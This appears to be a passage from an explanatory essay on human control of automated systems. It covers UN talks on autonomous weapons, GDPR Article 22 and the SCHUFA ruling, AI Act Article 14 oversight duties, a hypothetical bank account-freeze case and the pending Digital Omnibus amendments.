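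Hours before the experts adopted the report, Turkey said for the record that the phrase "control and human judgment" creates no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and does not require constant direct control, according to the automatic United Nations transcript. Turkey added that "must" in the report refers only to obligations that each state already has. Turkey is not a party to the additional protocol that contains the duty of constant care, and it refused to treat the report's wording as proof that a rule binds every state by custom. Norway's strongest legal argument therefore carries less weight with Turkey than with governments that have joined the protocol.

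Turkey also said that paragraph 36(d) does not rule out autonomous functions, such as navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a person has already authorised. Turkey would have had little need to say this if the paragraph let machines change their own missions, so some version of the demand for human authorisation seems to have survived Israel's objection. Turkey's statement binds no other government, but it shows that a state could join the consensus while thinking it had conceded very little.

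Austria was disappointed for that reason. It complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. It still wanted governments to negotiate a treaty based on what remained. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) similarly found that the report did not fully reflect the progress made in the talks but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

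### Two more years

The experts could only recommend next steps. The decision belonged to the convention's Review Conference in November 2026, which also needed consensus. Austria had warned in September that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not resolve the remaining disputes. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It called human control important for complying with the law, but said each state should choose the forms and methods of that control.

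The conference ended on 21 November with a promise of further talks to develop new rules within two years. Around 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules on a short timetable, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the agreement left open whether any future measures would be legally binding. A diplomat from a country that supports new laws called the outcome disappointing but said it could have been much worse.

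The United States and China reportedly reached an understanding of their own that month, when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026). No written statement released after the talks included that agreement. "Involved" is also a weaker word than those the experts had argued over in Geneva. It could describe an officer who approves every strike, or one who switches on a drone and then leaves it unsupervised.

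### What the agreed text rules out

Under the Geneva report, human judgment is needed even if a weapon obeys the law. Israel's proposed sentence focused on the outcome and came close to treating legal compliance as enough, but even Israel kept the statement that control and human judgment are needed. An army that let software start attacks without anyone having considered their likely effects would not be following the report. It might still deny breaking any law, since the report is not binding and governments disagree about how far it reflects existing obligations.

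People who want a human judgment on each strike can't claim that governments have accepted their position either. The report sets out how people should control weapons that select and engage targets without an operator's intervention. The experts would have had little reason to include this if they had agreed to forbid all such weapons. But the agreement doesn't stop a government from requiring approval of each strike in its own forces, or from seeking a treaty that requires it everywhere.

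These positions differ enough to allow for either a supervisor who can stop a weapon or a commander who only sets its limits beforehand, yet Israel, the Red Cross and Norway could all cite "control and human judgment" in support. Going by its arguments, Israel would accept the drone that has six hours to hunt armoured vehicles over 25 square kilometres, if the commander's preparations ensured that the attacks were lawful. The Red Cross would want the commander to be able to anticipate the effects of every strike, which is hardly possible over that much ground. Norway would also ask what the commander could do if a column of refugees came down the main road during those six hours.

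## What do European data protection law and the AI Act require?

European law contains a rule close to each position. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts important decisions about people that software makes without human involvement. Article 14 of the AI Act, a 2024 law, requires that people be able to supervise and stop certain risky AI systems.

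### A right that works as a ban

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right to avoid decisions "based solely on automated processing" if these have legal effects for them or affect them about as seriously. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The EU's highest court held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as SCHUFA, that this right is in principle a prohibition, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. Thomas Helbing's legal commentary, *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, connects the prohibition to human dignity, because it protects people from becoming the "mere object of a machine decision".

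There are three exceptions:

1. The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
2. EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights. The preamble gives the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as an example.
3. The person has explicitly consented.

Even then, the person has at least the right to have a human intervene, to put their side of the case and to contest the decision. Article 22 grants these rights directly when the decision is based on a contract or consent. The CJEU held that a law authorising such a decision must itself provide them.

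So Article 22 requires human judgment on each decision only in some cases. Unless an exception applies, a person must be involved in every significant decision. Under an exception, software may decide alone, and a human reviews the case afterwards if the affected person asks. That review may come too late to help in version C of the bank example, where a freeze ends after two days. Under the GDPR, organisations must respond to such requests without undue delay, but they can take up to a month.

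### How much involvement is enough?

Article 22 doesn't specify how much a human must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* describes processing as automated when it happens "without human intervention". Taken literally, that description would let a bank avoid Article 22 by having someone click a button.

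Europe's data protection regulators say in joint guidelines, revised in 2018, that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by inventing a role for a human. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the software's result without any real influence on it, the regulators still treat the decision as solely automated.

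The SCHUFA case raised a related problem, because the software and the person who used its output belonged to different companies. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to disclose the data it held on her and erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

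The CJEU set out three conditions for Article 22 to apply, and found that SCHUFA's scoring met them all:

1. There must be a decision. The Court read the word broadly enough to include calculating a score.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically.
3. It must have legal effects or affect the person about as seriously. A bank that received a low score refused the loan "in almost all cases".

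Calculating the score was therefore an automated decision, at least where lenders drew strongly on it. The Court's main practical reason was that applicants could otherwise be left without an explanation of their score. If only the lender's action counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring to the applicant, and the lender generally couldn't because it didn't know how the score was calculated.

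Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, pointed out that the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behaved. An agency whose scores lenders often overruled could argue that its case was different. The judgment didn't make SCHUFA's business illegal. It left the German court to examine whether national law authorised the scoring, and that court had serious doubts because the German statute regulated the use of scores but not their calculation.

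Under the judgment, Article 22 may apply to a decision even when a human gives the final approval. If the bank's officer in version A freezes nearly every account that the software flags, a customer could argue that the flag was the real decision. The bank could reply that the Court was worried about a gap between two companies, whereas here one bank holds all the information. The customer's argument would also apply to an officer who studied every case and rightly agreed with excellent software, because the Court considered how closely the outcome followed the score, not how carefully anyone had read the file.

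### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 applies only to AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. Their makers, whom the Act calls providers, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* sets out, the amount of oversight must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The people assigned to the job must be able to:

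1. understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
2. remain aware of their own possible automation bias;
3. interpret its output correctly;
4. decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

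The "safe state" matters because switching a system off can be dangerous. A machine that stops halfway through moving a heavy load might drop it.

This list resembles the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues proposed. The last two items concern causal power, and the first and third concern knowledge. But Article 14 requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and an overseer can be able to override an output without having looked at it. A provider could therefore satisfy the article with a system whose overseer sees only a small share of its decisions. A separate article requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

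### Two people for each match

Article 14(5) has a much stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have each verified and confirmed it. Both people are gates by Baum and Laux's causal test, so the article contains a per-decision rule even though the rest of it is about supervision.

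A hypothetical example shows why the rule requires two people. If each checker would wrongly confirm 30% of false matches and their mistakes were independent, both would confirm only 9% of them (0.3 × 0.3). But if both were fooled by the same strong resemblance, or trusted the same machine, the figure could be as high as 30%. The rule presumably requires them to check "separately" to get closer to the lower figure, though two people who both know that the system reported a match aren't fully independent.

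The rule requires two people to verify who somebody is, but not to judge whether stopping or arresting that person is justified. It also exempts police, migration, border control and asylum authorities where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. This exception could remove the second check where it matters most, because these authorities are the obvious users of such systems and a wrong match can lead them to detain someone.

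### Can supervision protect people better?

Baum and Laux argue that well-run oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act may protect people better than the human presence that Article 22 of the GDPR seems to require. They say an organisation could satisfy the wording of Article 22 with a human check that is only a "perfunctory gate", whereas Article 14 requires a means of intervening that someone is prepared and able to use.

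This is a fair criticism of the wording, but regulators don't apply Article 22 that way. Under their guidelines, a decision still counts as solely automated if the human review is perfunctory. Baum and Laux are comparing Article 14 at its best with a reading of Article 22 that regulators have rejected. But a bank can break the guidelines for years before anyone checks, and Article 22, unlike Article 14, doesn't list what the bank's officer needs.

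Article 14's standard is also hard to apply. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it remains hard to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers understand a system's limits well enough. An inspector can much more easily check that a stop button works than check that the overseer would press it in time. Planting mistakes among real cases to see whether the overseer catches them would help, but Article 14 doesn't mention it.

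The two articles also protect different people. Imagine that software wrongly refuses two students a loan because it misreads money from their families, and only one of them complains. Article 22 can help her, since she can require a human to intervene in her case even where an exception allows automated decisions. Article 14 gives her no such right, because it puts duties on the provider. Elsewhere, the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) lets people affected by many high-risk systems ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but this right does not include a new decision.

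The student who gives up may benefit more from Article 14, because an overseer who notices the software's error can have it corrected for everyone, including people who never knew they had grounds to complain.

A lender using high-risk software has to comply with both laws, so good supervision can't replace the rights in Article 22. Article 14 also covers software that advises a human decision-maker, and its warning about automation bias applies particularly to such systems. A loan officer could therefore both make the decision and oversee the software. Baum and Laux warn that an officer in this double role may lose the distance that good oversight needs. They recommend that somebody independent also review the overall pattern of decisions, and that the system flag when the officer's judgments differ from an independent benchmark.

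### The bank's three versions

A freeze that leaves a customer unable to pay the rent very probably affects them seriously enough for Article 22. However, the bank's software is probably not high-risk under the AI Act, so Article 14 would probably not apply to it. Annex III of the Act lists software that evaluates people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but exempts systems used to detect financial fraud. Article 14 would apply if the bank used similar software to decide who gets a loan.

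In version A, the officer approves each freeze, and Article 22 doesn't restrict the freezes if the officer really judges each one. But the officer has only 30 seconds for each of 1,000 freezes a day, so the bank would struggle to show that the officer considers all the relevant data. The freezes would probably count as solely automated despite the approvals.

Version B is harder to classify. Suppose the officer has time to study 75 of the day's 1,000 freezes before they take effect. The bank could argue that the officer considered each of those 75, had the power to change it, and let it stand. A customer could answer that the software would have frozen the account anyway. Nobody looked at the other 925 files, so the officer's power to veto those freezes is a weak basis for claiming human involvement.

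Every freeze in version C is solely automated, so the bank needs an exception. It could argue that automated freezes are necessary to perform its contract with customers, but a person could make the same decisions, as in version A. It could ask for explicit consent, but the GDPR requires consent to be freely given, which is doubtful if customers who refuse can't have an account. A law that authorises automated fraud checks would be the safest basis. The bank would then have to let customers reach a human, which version C as described doesn't do.

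If Article 14 did apply, version B would fit it most naturally, provided the officer had usable information and a working veto. Version A could also comply if the officer could stop the software as well as refuse individual freezes. Version C would probably fail if nobody could interrupt the software until the next day. Limits set in the morning count as oversight under Baum and Laux's definition only if the person who set them can also monitor the system and intervene.

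### New dates and a pending change

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law, has changed the AI Act but not yet the GDPR. The National Law Review reported that the amendment to the AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for the uses listed in Annex III, including credit assessment and remote biometric identification, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. Until these duties start, Article 14 has no practical effect, so it does not yet require two people to check for false biometric matches.

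The Commission also proposed rewriting Article 22. According to Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, the article would list when organisations may make automated decisions, instead of stating a right not to be subject to them. A decision could also count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the rewrite turns a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions, and could make human intervention a formality.

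In February 2026, the EU's data protection authorities, the EDPB and EDPS, supported simplification but raised concerns about the package (*Digital Omnibus*, 2026). They wanted to keep the prohibition in principle and, as Lexgo reported, to state explicitly that individuals can invoke Article 22 themselves. National governments agreed their negotiating position on the data protection changes on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament still had none four days later (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). Until Parliament and the governments agree on a text, the existing Article 22 applies.

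The Commission's wording would help the bank most in version C. The bank could rely on its contract even if an officer could have decided each freeze, but it would still have to show that freezing accounts was necessary to perform the contract and give customers a human who could review the freeze. It could then let the software decide first in all 1,000 cases and have a person judge only those where a customer complained.
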